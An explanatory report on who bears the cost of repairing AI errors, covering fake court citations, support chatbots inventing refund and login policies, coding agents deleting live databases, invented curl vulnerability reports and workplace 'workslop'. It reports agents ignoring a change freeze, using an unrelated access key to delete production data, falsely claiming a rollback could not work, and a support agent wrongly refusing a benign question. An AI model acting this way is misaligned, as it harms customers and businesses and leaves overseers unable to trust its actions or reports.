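Some courts try to prevent fabricated citations by requiring certification in advance. Florida has amended its rules so that filings must include verification that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for its whole region but declined to adopt one. In *Williams*, Lagesen required a certificate only if the same lawyer files the replacement brief. The lawyer would have to certify that she drafted it without generative AI, read every source in it and verified that each one exists.

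A certificate adds little, because lawyers already certify that existing law supports a brief when they sign it. The Oregon court relied on that rule to penalise the lawyers in *Williams*. Someone who signs a brief without checking the citations can just as easily sign a certificate. In an Indiana case on Charlotin's list, a self-represented plaintiff got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", and the index contained more hallucinations. A certificate may still prompt some people to check, and it makes ignorance a weaker excuse.

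Some US courts want detailed labels on any document created or edited with AI, so that judges know which filings to examine closely, according to an NPR report summarised by heise, a German technology news site. One lawyer told NPR that this would be of little use, because ordinary law firm software now includes AI and almost every document would need a label. Judges could not then use the labels to choose which filings to check. A labelled brief may also have no false citations, and a lawyer who copied a false citation from an AI answer in a web search may not realise that the brief needs a label.

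Courts would learn more if filers provided a copy of each cited decision or a working link to it, which is close to what the Sixth Circuit demanded from Irion and Egli. Filers who had to do this would usually discover before filing if a case did not exist. Self-represented litigants would need free access to the decisions, and someone would still have to read each one to check whether it supports the argument.

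## Support staff who repair what AI agents said or did

An AI agent can carry out tasks, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking, as well as answer questions. A company that puts one on its help line (the deployer) also employs the support staff who deal with its mistakes, so the company pays for part of the cleanup. By contrast, when a lawyer cites fake cases, the cost falls mainly on the other side. The rest of the burden falls on customers, who spend hours on hold or writing emails, and no company records that time.

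Independent data are weaker for support staff than for clinicians, courts, open-source maintainers or office colleagues. Only the company can see how long its staff spend on a case. Most public information comes from firms that sell AI agents, consultancies that advise on them, unions, and customers with complaints. Nobody appears to have published a study that times staff as they repair an AI agent's errors.

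### Wrong statements and wrong actions

An AI agent can tell a customer something false, such as an invented refund rule, or it can do something wrong, such as refunding the wrong person, closing an account or deleting data. Staff go through much the same steps after either kind of error, but each step usually takes longer after a wrong action:

| Repair step | The agent invented a refund rule | The agent issued refunds in error |
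|---|---|---|
| Find the affected customers | Search the transcripts for every wording of the rule | Search the payment records and separate wrong refunds from right ones |
| Reconstruct what happened | Read the conversations | Read the conversations and the logs of each system the agent used |
| Reverse it | Correct the agent's instructions or source material | Recover the money and correct the accounts |
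| Explain | Tell customers the real rule | Tell customers why the company wants its money back |
| Compensate | Honour the rule for people who relied on it | Cover any charges the customer ran up as a result |

Staff who catch an AI agent's false statement before anyone believes it may only need to send a correction. A wrong action can be harder to repair because it takes effect at once, and other systems and people then act on it. If an agent cancels an order by mistake, the warehouse may sell the item to someone else before anyone notices, and staff then have two customers to satisfy.

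Staff can reopen a closed account, and they can restore deleted data if a separate copy exists. They cannot undo some other actions, such as a wire transfer that the recipient refuses to return (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). They also cannot take back private details that an agent has sent to a stranger.

### False policies at Air Canada and Cursor

A false statement can cost as much as a wrong action once a customer has acted on it. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two last-minute tickets and applied for the refund within a week.

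*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes a dispute that lasted 15 months. Moffatt exchanged emails with the airline's staff that winter and sent them a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline says it offered a $200 coupon, but it did not refund the difference in fares, and Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which handles small claims.

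Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees.

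None of that money paid for Moffatt's time. Air Canada's staff also spent time on the emails, and an employee argued its case, over a refund of about $650. If the first employee to see the screenshot had been allowed to honour the chatbot's promise, one email might have fixed the mistake.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. Small-claims decisions also do not bind other courts. But the principle has held up. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots invent policies.

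In April 2025, the code editor Cursor was logging some users out when they switched between devices. Users who asked why got an email from "Sam", an AI bot, citing a rule that Cursor did not have. The email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, corrected the false policy himself on Reddit and Hacker News. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes both posts. The company refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labelling AI-written support emails. It also fixed the bug that had been logging out users on slow connections. Goldman reports that users were already cancelling their subscriptions by then.

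The invented policy made the bug harder to find, because it gave customers a reason to stop reporting it. A support worker who didn't know why users were losing their sessions might have asked an engineer. Truell didn't say in his posts how many customers received the false answer or how long the repair took. But by posting in public, he reached customers the company might never have identified from its emails.

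### Deleted databases

The most detailed accounts of repairing a wrong action involve AI agents that write software, not ones that answer customers. They are still relevant because customers increasingly want AI support agents to act for them. Gartner (2026), which sells advice to customer service managers, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found that 58% of those who used generative AI had used it to complete a task on their behalf.

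In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also told him he could not recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. He tried anyway, and wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

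The false statement about the rollback could have done Lemkin more harm than the deletion, because if he had believed it, he might have rebuilt the records by hand. It also shows why staff need logs that the agent did not write, since an agent's explanation of what it did can be wrong like any of its other output. Replit's staff worked through the weekend to separate test databases from live ones, according to the chief executive's post, quoted by SFist (2025).

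PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database one weekend in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a login problem while working on a test system. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the live database, so the agent deleted both within nine seconds.

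The most recent copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had joined in the past three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

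Railway later recovered the data, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). That presumably spared PocketOS much of the billing work, but it came too late to prevent Saturday's emergency work. The rental firms had chosen neither the coding agent nor Railway, so their share of that work was an externality.

Crane was in dispute with both suppliers when he wrote his account and had already contacted lawyers. He described the agent as only part of the problem. The access key, which PocketOS had created for managing web addresses, could also delete live data, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. A careless employee could have done the same damage. Separate backups and keys with narrower permissions would have made the damage much cheaper to repair in either case.

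### The voice bot at Commonwealth Bank

Support staff can also have more work when managers overestimate how much work an AI system will save. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro.

According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, the bank's staff instead saw calls rising, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that it had apologised to the employees.

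None of this shows that the bot's errors caused the extra calls. The bot may have handled 2,000 calls a week while demand grew by more than that for other reasons. In that case the bot saved work, and the bank mistook the saving for a fall in total calls.

The reversal did not undo all the harm to staff. Michael West Media's *Worker who lost job to chatbot confronts bank bosses* (2025) reports that Kathryn Sullivan, one of the 45, told the annual meeting in October that some of the jobs the bank offered back were not the ones people had lost. Sullivan had worked at the bank for 25 years and had spent the past few writing scripts for its chatbot and testing its answers, so the bank had also nearly lost someone who knew where the chatbot tended to go wrong.

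The payments company Klarna and the carmaker Ford are also rehiring after replacing workers with AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026). Klarna had announced in early 2024 that its AI assistants were doing the work of about 700 people, according to ITPro's *‘Digital first, but not digital only’*. Rehiring suggests that a company underestimated how much work would be left for people, but it doesn't show how much of that work is repairing AI errors and how much is handling ordinary requests that AI could not.

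### Containment rates and handling times

Companies often judge an AI support agent by its containment rate, the share of customer contacts it closes without human staff. Contained contacts include customers who gave up in frustration as well as those who got the right answer. If a customer phones the next day about the same problem, the company may log the call as a new contact without linking it to the failed chat.

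Suppose 100 customers contact a shop and its AI agent closes 80 of the chats. Ten of those 80 customers give up, and another 15 phone the next day. The containment rate is 80%, but the agent solved only 55 problems. Staff have 35 customers to help, including the 15 who phoned, whose calls look like new inquiries.

Salesforce's *How to Measure AI Success Without Losing the Human* advises companies to count a contact as contained only if the customer needed no further help. It also warns that an AI agent can cost more than the people it replaced once a company counts maintenance and the cases passed to staff. Salesforce sells AI agents, so this warning runs against its obvious interest, but the company gives no figures to support it.

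Average handling time, which is how long staff spend on each contact, can mislead in the other direction. Suppose staff handle 70 routine contacts that take four minutes each and 30 difficult ones that take twelve. They spend 640 minutes, or an average of 6.4 minutes per contact. If an AI agent resolves 60 of the routine contacts, staff spend only 400 minutes on the rest, but their average rises to ten. A manager who looks only at the average might think staff have slowed down.

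Their work has also become harder, since difficult cases now fill 90% of their time instead of 56%. If each of those customers arrives angry after a failed chat and takes three minutes longer, the average rises again, to about twelve minutes. Only this second increase is time spent on cleanup, but the average doesn't separate it from the change in the mix of cases.

Some customers will ask for a person even when the AI agent is right. Bain's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025) argues that people who would accept a refusal from a human will appeal the same refusal from a bot. Staff then have to repeat the answer. Bain, a consultancy, does not say how often this happens, but its argument is consistent with Gartner's survey, in which 87% of customers considered it essential that companies using generative AI offer a way to reach a human.

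From January 2027, California will set a 15-minute limit for putting customers through to a human or scheduling a return call, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The limit applies to companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million, and they face fines of up to $5,000 per violation. Some customers who would have given up will then reach staff, which moves the work of correcting the AI's errors from the customer to the company and makes it visible in the company's records.

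### The Taobao experiment

The closest thing to a measurement of staff time comes from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial from August 2024 with 647 support workers and 680,676 chats. One of the researchers works for Alibaba. About half the workers supervised an AI agent that handled standardised requests, and they handled all other chats themselves. The rest worked without the agent.

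The agent took on 11,069 chats, and workers had to take over 65% of them. Wang and colleagues compared each one with a similar chat that a person had handled from start to finish:

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Chat length | Customers who returned within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a request beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
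| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| A worker stepped in before any flag | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

The chats that workers took over may have been harder from the start, in ways the matching could not account for, so the agent may not have caused all of their extra length. The agent also probably finished the easiest chats alone, so the 64.6% saving is likely an overestimate. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. Chats on standardised requests were 16.8% shorter on average in the group with the agent, even though workers took over most of the agent's chats.

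Chat length doesn't measure staff time, because Taobao's workers handle about three chats at once and are active for 248 of the 462 seconds that a typical chat lasts. When a worker takes over a chat, its length also includes the part that the AI agent handled, so it doesn't show whether the worker spent more or less time on it than on an ordinary chat.

Taobao pays these workers per chat, so a difficult takeover takes more of the worker's time but adds nothing to Alibaba's wage bill. But Taobao also paid them for chats that the agent finished alone. Whether workers gained overall depends on how much time the work took, which nobody measured.

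Workers put less effort into chats with frustrated customers, replying more slowly and sending fewer messages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little chance of rescuing these conversations. The pay scheme may have contributed, because workers apparently earned a quality bonus on their own chats but not on those assigned to the AI agent. Workers who stepped in early did better, which supports letting staff take over before the software prompts them.

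The trial is also the best evidence that an agent can help staff. Workers with the agent were 1.8% faster on chats it took no part in, and earned slightly higher ratings on them, because they had more attention to spare. Although the agent was eligible for only about 6% of chats, chat length fell by 3.2% overall, with no clear change in ratings or return visits.

The agent also did not seem to end many chats with the problem still unsolved. Customers came back about the same issue within a week after 43% of all chats, most of which human staff had handled. When the agent had finished the chat alone, customers were no more likely to return, but they were clearly less satisfied. The return rate also doesn't count any customers who gave up.

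Results can also differ between workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports another Alibaba experiment, in which AI assisted support staff instead of replacing them in the chat. Response times fell by about 12% in one group of workers and rose by about 9% in another, whose customers were also more likely to come back within ten minutes.

### Where agents reduce the load

Support agents do best on routine requests, where the answer is the same for everyone and errors are easy to notice. Bain finds that US bank and telecoms customers give simple digital service fairly good scores, mostly between 40 and 50 on its scale. Scores for complex problems are close to zero or below.

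Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes how the company tested its own product, Agentforce, on its help site. Ten months after the launch in autumn 2024, the agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week and resolving about 85% of them. Customers chose whether to use it and could ask for a person at any time, which makes the figure more credible than one from a system customers can't leave. But the paper does not define "resolved", and customers with hard problems may have avoided the agent. Even at 85%, the agent would leave about 6,750 conversations a week unresolved.

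The account is unusually open about the work behind these results. In the early weeks, one manager spent hours each day reading transcripts. The agent recommended a competitor's product. After staff told it not to discuss competitors, it refused to answer a customer's question about connecting Microsoft Teams. It also cited release notes from 2018, so the team cleared out old help pages. Much of this work was checking conversations, most of which were presumably fine. Another manager said his need for staff "has not diminished", although he no longer had to hire people for menial tasks.

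AI can also save time when a human stays in charge of the conversation. At L'Oréal, giving a customer a discount code used to take an adviser ten minutes and about 15 screens, and now takes a single prompt. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports a 64% fall in the time spent on each case. Advisers could therefore check every code before sending it and still save a lot of time.

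Even Cursor has expanded its use of AI support since the invented login policy. Truell told a conference in December 2025 that an AI help desk handles 80% of his employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). Its mistakes affect colleagues, who can complain directly to the people running it.

A company's own agent may also spare staff from correcting other chatbots. In Gartner's survey, about three times as many customers had used an outside tool such as ChatGPT in their latest service interaction as had used the company's own chatbot. When an outside tool invents a refund rule, support staff have to correct it without a transcript of the conversation. An agent with access to the company's policies and the customer's account should make such errors less often.

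## False security reports sent to the curl project

Companies that run AI support agents pay the staff who repair the agents' mistakes, but the developers who check security reports for curl get nothing from the people who send them. curl is an open source program that moves data between computers over the internet, and anyone can read its code and use it free. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by curl's creator and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reports that curl runs in up to 30 billion places, including phones, cars and games consoles. The project has one full-time employee, and some of the developers who check reports have only a few hours a week for it.

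Nearly all the figures on this case come from Stenberg, who does much of the checking and is plainly fed up with it. But curl publishes the reports it receives after dealing with them, so others can check his account.

### A reward with no entry cost

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reports of real vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. People sent their reports through HackerOne, a website that runs such programmes.

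Somebody has to read each report quickly, because if it is true, attackers may find the same flaw. In September 2025, curl's security team had seven members and sent a first response within an hour on average, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Assessing the claim then took from hours to several days and required someone who knew the code well, since behaviour that looks alarming may be deliberate and documented. The team puts this work ahead of everything else, so a false report also delays ordinary bug fixes.

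Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report took three or four people half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. He added that a colleague might have only three hours a week for curl, so one bad report can take all of that time.

Sending a report takes very little effort by comparison. Before chatbots, finding something to report took skill and time, which limited the number of reports. Now anyone can ask a chatbot to find a flaw in curl and paste the answer into a form. If one such report in a hundred earned the minimum reward, the sender would make an average of $5 per report for a few minutes' work. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send bad reports, but they can open a new account.

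Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, reading them would cost $128,000. When a stranger scans curl, they pay only for the scan, and curl's team reads the findings.

### The report of May 2025

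On 4 May 2025 a HackerOne user reported a serious flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. The report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), claims that a malicious server can tell curl that two streams of data depend on each other. This would supposedly corrupt curl's memory and crash it, or let the attacker run code on the victim's computer.

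The report looks like careful work. It includes code for the malicious server, a script to launch the attack, and a session in GDB, a debugger that lets developers pause a program and inspect its memory. The session shows curl crashing inside a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. One of the processor's registers holds 0x4141414141414141, which is the letter A eight times. A real attack of this kind would leave that value there, because the server code sends long runs of the letter A.

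But curl has no such function, the crash does not happen, and the debugging session and register contents are made up, according to Stenberg's slides for his February talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026). The name is plausible because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3. Someone who couldn't find the function in curl's own code would also have had to check the library. Stenberg told his audience he had wasted "far too much time" on the report, but didn't say how much.

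A debugging session normally saves the curl team work because it shows that the reporter saw the crash. This one was invented, which made it worse than no evidence, just as an invented court case with a docket number is worse than a vague reference to "settled law".

Asking the reporter for details doesn't help much if the reporter pastes the question into the chatbot. In December 2023 someone reported a memory error in curl's code for WebSocket, another web protocol. Stenberg writes in his post *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that within 19 minutes he had read the code three times without finding the error. He asked the reporter where it was, got a series of invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon.

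Two days after the HTTP/3 report, Stenberg announced that reporters would have to declare any use of AI, and that the project would ban anyone who sent what he called AI slop. "If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time," he wrote, in a statement quoted on the software developer Willison's blog. Brockmeier writes that the declaration worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Banned users could come back under another name. Stenberg also ridiculed offenders in public, which helped a little. One told him that he had ruined their professional life. In the 16 January 2026 issue of his email newsletter, *Daniel's week*, he defended ridiculing offenders but conceded that an offender might be a teenager who had made one mistake.

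### Reports and hours

curl received 86 reports in 2024 and 181 in 2025, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 2 January 2026. Over the same period the share that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to less than 5%. Applied to the yearly totals, those rates give about 13 real vulnerabilities in 2024 and at most nine in 2025. The number of other reports rose by about 100, from 73 to 172.

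Those extra reports took the team between 150 and 1,200 hours in the year, at 1.5 to 12 hours each. The true figure is probably closer to 150 hours (about four weeks of full-time work) than to 1,200, since Stenberg gave three hours per person as an occasional maximum.

AI did not cause all of the increase. Some of the extra reports described ordinary bugs that were worth fixing, and people sent curl plenty of bad reports before they had chatbots. Stenberg's spring 2025 post *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in* lists 520 reports over the bounty's first six years. Of these, 78 were vulnerabilities, 104 were ordinary bugs, and 338 (65%) were neither. The team had marked only 11 of those 338 as AI slop.

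He estimated that slop made up about 20% of submissions in July 2025 and 30–70% in February 2026. The later estimate is a wide range because people hide their use of AI and some people write nonsense without it.

The problem was worst that winter. In the week before Christmas the team received 12 reports through HackerOne and confirmed none of them, Stenberg wrote on 20 December 2025. The next week it received nine, one of which was real. On 27 December he described a 736-line report that, by his estimate, needed only 20 lines. In January seven reports arrived within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. By 16 January the project had received 20 reports that month, a rate of more than 450 a year.

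### The end of the payments

The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. He hoped that without a reward people would stop submitting "made up lies".

Ending the rewards could also drive away good researchers, since people who find flaws for a living can go to a project that still pays. Stenberg had raised this concern the previous July and wondered whether the project would have to accept that loss. He believed that the best researchers would keep reporting anyway. He decided against charging a fee for each report, partly because handling international payments would create more work.

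It was also unclear how much of the problem the bounty payments caused. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, and found that the other projects' report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly. An audience member at Stenberg's February talk came from a project that had never paid for reports but had seen a 600% increase in them.

### Better reports, and many more of them

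Submissions fell at first, though Stenberg reported on 12 February 2026 that some slop was still arriving. The fall is weak evidence about the effect of ending payments, because curl had moved from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub at the same time, and some reporters may not have known where to go. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

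Reports then returned in greater numbers than before, but most were now good. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop had stopped being a problem, that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15–16% of them were real vulnerabilities. By late May the project was getting more than one report a day. In October it published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release, according to his newsletter of 16 October. So people kept reporting real vulnerabilities after the bounty ended. Finding one in a program as famous as curl is good for a researcher's reputation, which may be reward enough when an AI tool does most of the searching.

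Better AI tools are a more likely cause of the improvement in reports than the end of curl's payments. Developers from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same change. Stenberg noted on 11 April that the Internet Bug Bounty, which funded curl's rewards, had also paused its payouts, so the payments might have stopped anyway.

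The team found the large number of good reports harder to handle than the slop. Stenberg wrote in May that he was spending almost all his days on them and that his wife had begun to worry about his hours. The project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg recalls in *What the bliss taught us* that within days the developers were again working on features and documentation they had neglected for months.

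In mid-October the curl team was receiving about ten reports a day and changed its policy again. Since 26 October people have had to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) calls this part of a survival strategy. The change gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. Each report takes as much work as before, but outsiders can now help with it.

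More than 200 people contributed code to curl between January and Stenberg's newsletter of 21 November, a record for the project. Many of the newcomers use AI, and reviewing their contributions also takes some of Stenberg's time. On 5 December he wrote that security reports were still numerous and that 19 vulnerabilities were waiting for publication.

### Cleanup and repair

AI has also helped curl. By February 2026 Stenberg had fixed more than 100 bugs that AI tools had found and every other method had missed. The tools can detect, for example, when a comment doesn't match what the code does. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* cites an interview in which he credits AI-assisted reports with more than a hundred corrections, which may well be mostly the same ones. In May 2025 he had not yet seen a valid report made with AI, but according to his newsletter of 13 December 2025, AI tools had found all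 three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's OSS Scanner, found one of curl's worst flaws in years. During an upload, a malicious server could make curl reuse memory it had already released, and possibly run the attacker's code. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

False and true reports both take up the team's time, but only the false ones add to the work of correcting AI errors. The team had to disprove the HTTP/3 report only because someone sent it, and doing so made curl no safer. Curl's own developers had introduced the upload flaw and were responsible for fixing it no matter who found it, so that repair does not count as correcting an AI error.

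Many reports fall somewhere in between. After the September discovery curl joined Anthropic's scanning programme, and in November it received 45 findings at once, all labelled as vulnerabilities. Stenberg sorts them in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

| The team's verdict | Findings | Cleanup | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability | 5 | Lowering one exaggerated severity rating | Fix the code and write a security advisory |
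| An ordinary bug | 36 | Establishing that it is not a security problem | Fix the code |
| Not a bug | 3 | All the work | None |
| Completely wrong | 1 | All the work | None |

The fix proposed in the completely wrong finding would have replaced correct code with code containing the flaw the finding described. A tired developer who accepted it would have made curl less safe.

The 36 ordinary bugs are harder to classify than the table suggests. They were real, but Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find problems no user has run into, often through combinations of options that nobody would choose. Without AI, some of these bugs would have sat in the code for decades and done no harm, so fixing them is repair work the team would never have had to do. The useful repairs also arrive all at once instead of over many years.

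More cleanup also remains than Stenberg's current description of the slop as "gone" might suggest. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs and about 15% real vulnerabilities, leaving about 42% that were neither. At May's rate of one report a day, that share would be about 150 reports a year, not far below the total for 2025. Many of these are presumably honest misreadings of the documentation or duplicates from people running the same tools, rather than inventions.

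Stenberg finds that good reports take longer to process than bad ones, so the total hours spent on AI reports rise as the tools improve. That total would make 2026 look far worse than 2025, because it combines time spent on false reports with time spent fixing real bugs. Better tools and more careful senders would reduce the time spent on false reports, but fixing bugs requires more developers, and somebody has to pay them. Stenberg has asked the companies that build curl into their products to buy support contracts. During the July pause, only paying customers could count on his help, but no new companies signed up.

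## Poor AI-written work passed between colleagues

curl's developers could refuse reports from strangers for a month, but an office worker who gets a bad report from a colleague usually has to do something with it. Researchers at Stanford University's Social Media Lab and BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a coaching company, call such work "workslop" if AI produced it. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* defines it as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to advance the task. A ten-page summary that never mentions the decision its reader has to make would qualify, even if every sentence in it were true. The reader still has to work out what is missing, ask the sender or do the job again.

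### The survey

In August and September 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers. Of these, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and they lost an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to each incident. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each person affected. A larger share of the workers surveyed, 53%, said that at least some of the work they sent might be workslop.

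About 40% of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, 18% went from staff to managers and 16% from managers to staff, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. The remaining quarter may have come from clients or others outside the recipient's chain of command.

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* reports that 54% of managers had received workslop, compared with 38.5% of staff who don't manage anyone. Some managers told the researchers that they had redone a direct report's project or sent it back for heavy revision, according to Fortune (2025).

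Whether poor work is passed up or down matters to the employer because a manager's time costs more. Suppose a junior employee on $30 an hour saves 90 minutes by using a chatbot, which is worth $45 to the company. If a manager on $70 an hour then spends an hour repairing the result, the company loses $25 overall, even though the two employees worked half an hour less in total. Work passed down from a manager is cheaper to repair but harder to refuse, since few people will ask their boss to redo a strategy paper.

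### How the $9 million adds up

BetterUp estimates that a company with 10,000 employees loses $9 million a year. The calculation is 10,000 employees × 40% affected × $186 a month × 12 months, or $8.93 million. Some accounts apply the $186 to all employees, not just those affected. Jacobs, for example, writes "$186 per employee per month" in an article for accountants. If that were right, the total would be $22 million.

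According to Nolan (2025), *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*, the researchers calculated the $186 from the time people said they spent and the salaries they reported. *Workslop* (Liebscher, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the survey, uses 962 of the responses and gives the time as about 3.4 hours a month for each recipient. Dividing the $186 by those hours gives about $55 an hour, or a salary of about $114,000 a year. This seems high for ordinary desk workers, perhaps because managers earn more and also receive more workslop.

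On those salaries, $9 million is about 0.8% of the company's payroll. The researchers announced their findings in *Harvard Business Review* under a headline that described workslop as "destroying productivity", which overstates a loss of less than 1%.

### Weaknesses in the answers

Nobody logged the time, so respondents had to recall a month of interruptions. They also had to judge whether AI had produced the work. *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) quotes the question, which covered work that people believed was AI-generated and that "seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort". One possible sign it listed was that the work "sounded different than normal". A bad report that a colleague wrote without AI could easily fit that description.

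Suspicion of AI may itself make work look worse. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had.

The survey's figures are also hard to reconcile. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. But at nearly two hours per incident and 3.4 hours a month, a typical recipient deals with fewer than two incidents a month. For both figures to be right, recipients would have to get only about five to eleven pieces of work a month from their colleagues, depending on whether the 15.4% includes people who received no workslop. The question counted emails as work, and many desk workers get more than eleven emails in a morning. Respondents most likely counted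 every irritating message when they estimated the share, but only the worst cases when they estimated the time.

Collins also points out that about 10% of respondents said they saw colleagues who sent them workslop as more creative, capable and trustworthy. He takes this as a sign that some respondents answered carelessly.

Other weaknesses in BetterUp's $9 million estimate would make it too low. A recipient who doesn't notice that a document lacks substance reports no lost time, and may pass it on. That could be one reason more people admitted sending workslop than reported receiving it. BetterUp calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling" because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff who quit.

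BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the answer. It reports that trust within a team reduces workslop by 61%, says better AI tools won't provide that trust, and ends by advertising its own coaching platform. But the 61% is a correlation in a survey, and teams that trust each other may differ in many other ways. Better AI tools might well reduce workslop too.

### Twenty minutes more

The $9 million figure includes all the time people spent on workslop, as if they would otherwise have received good work or none. Collins, who has spent plenty of time repairing poor work written by people, objects that those who send slop made with AI would probably have sent poor work without it.

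BetterUp has published a comparison with work done without AI, but left it out of the headline. Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, told Jacobs that an incident takes nearly two hours, "about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI". If workslop replaced poor work that people produced just as often, AI would be responsible for only those 20 minutes, about a sixth of the total. The yearly cost attributable to AI would then fall from $9 million to about $1.5 million, or from $186 a month per recipient to $32.

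The added cost is higher if some of the documents would never have existed without AI, and it depends on how many there are:

| Assumption | Added time per incident (average) | Yearly cost for 10,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, none of the incidents would have happened | 116 minutes | $8.9 million |
| Without AI, a quarter would not have happened and the rest would have taken 20 minutes less | 44 minutes | $3.4 million |
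| Without AI, all would have happened but taken 20 minutes less | 20 minutes | $1.5 million |

The figure of a quarter is only an illustration, since the survey did not measure how many incidents AI created. But under the last assumption, an employer that banned AI would still have five sixths of the problem.

The 20 minutes can also mean two different things. Liebscher's wording suggests that a recipient would also have spent more than an hour and a half on work the sender did without AI. In that case the company saves time overall whenever AI saves the sender more than 20 minutes, and a tool that drafts whole reports should easily save that much. BetterUp's article says instead that the repair takes 20 minutes longer than "if the sender had done the work themselves". This could mean that the sender would have needed about an hour and a half to do the job properly, and that the recipient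 needed nearly two hours to do it instead. The company would then lose at least 20 minutes on each incident.

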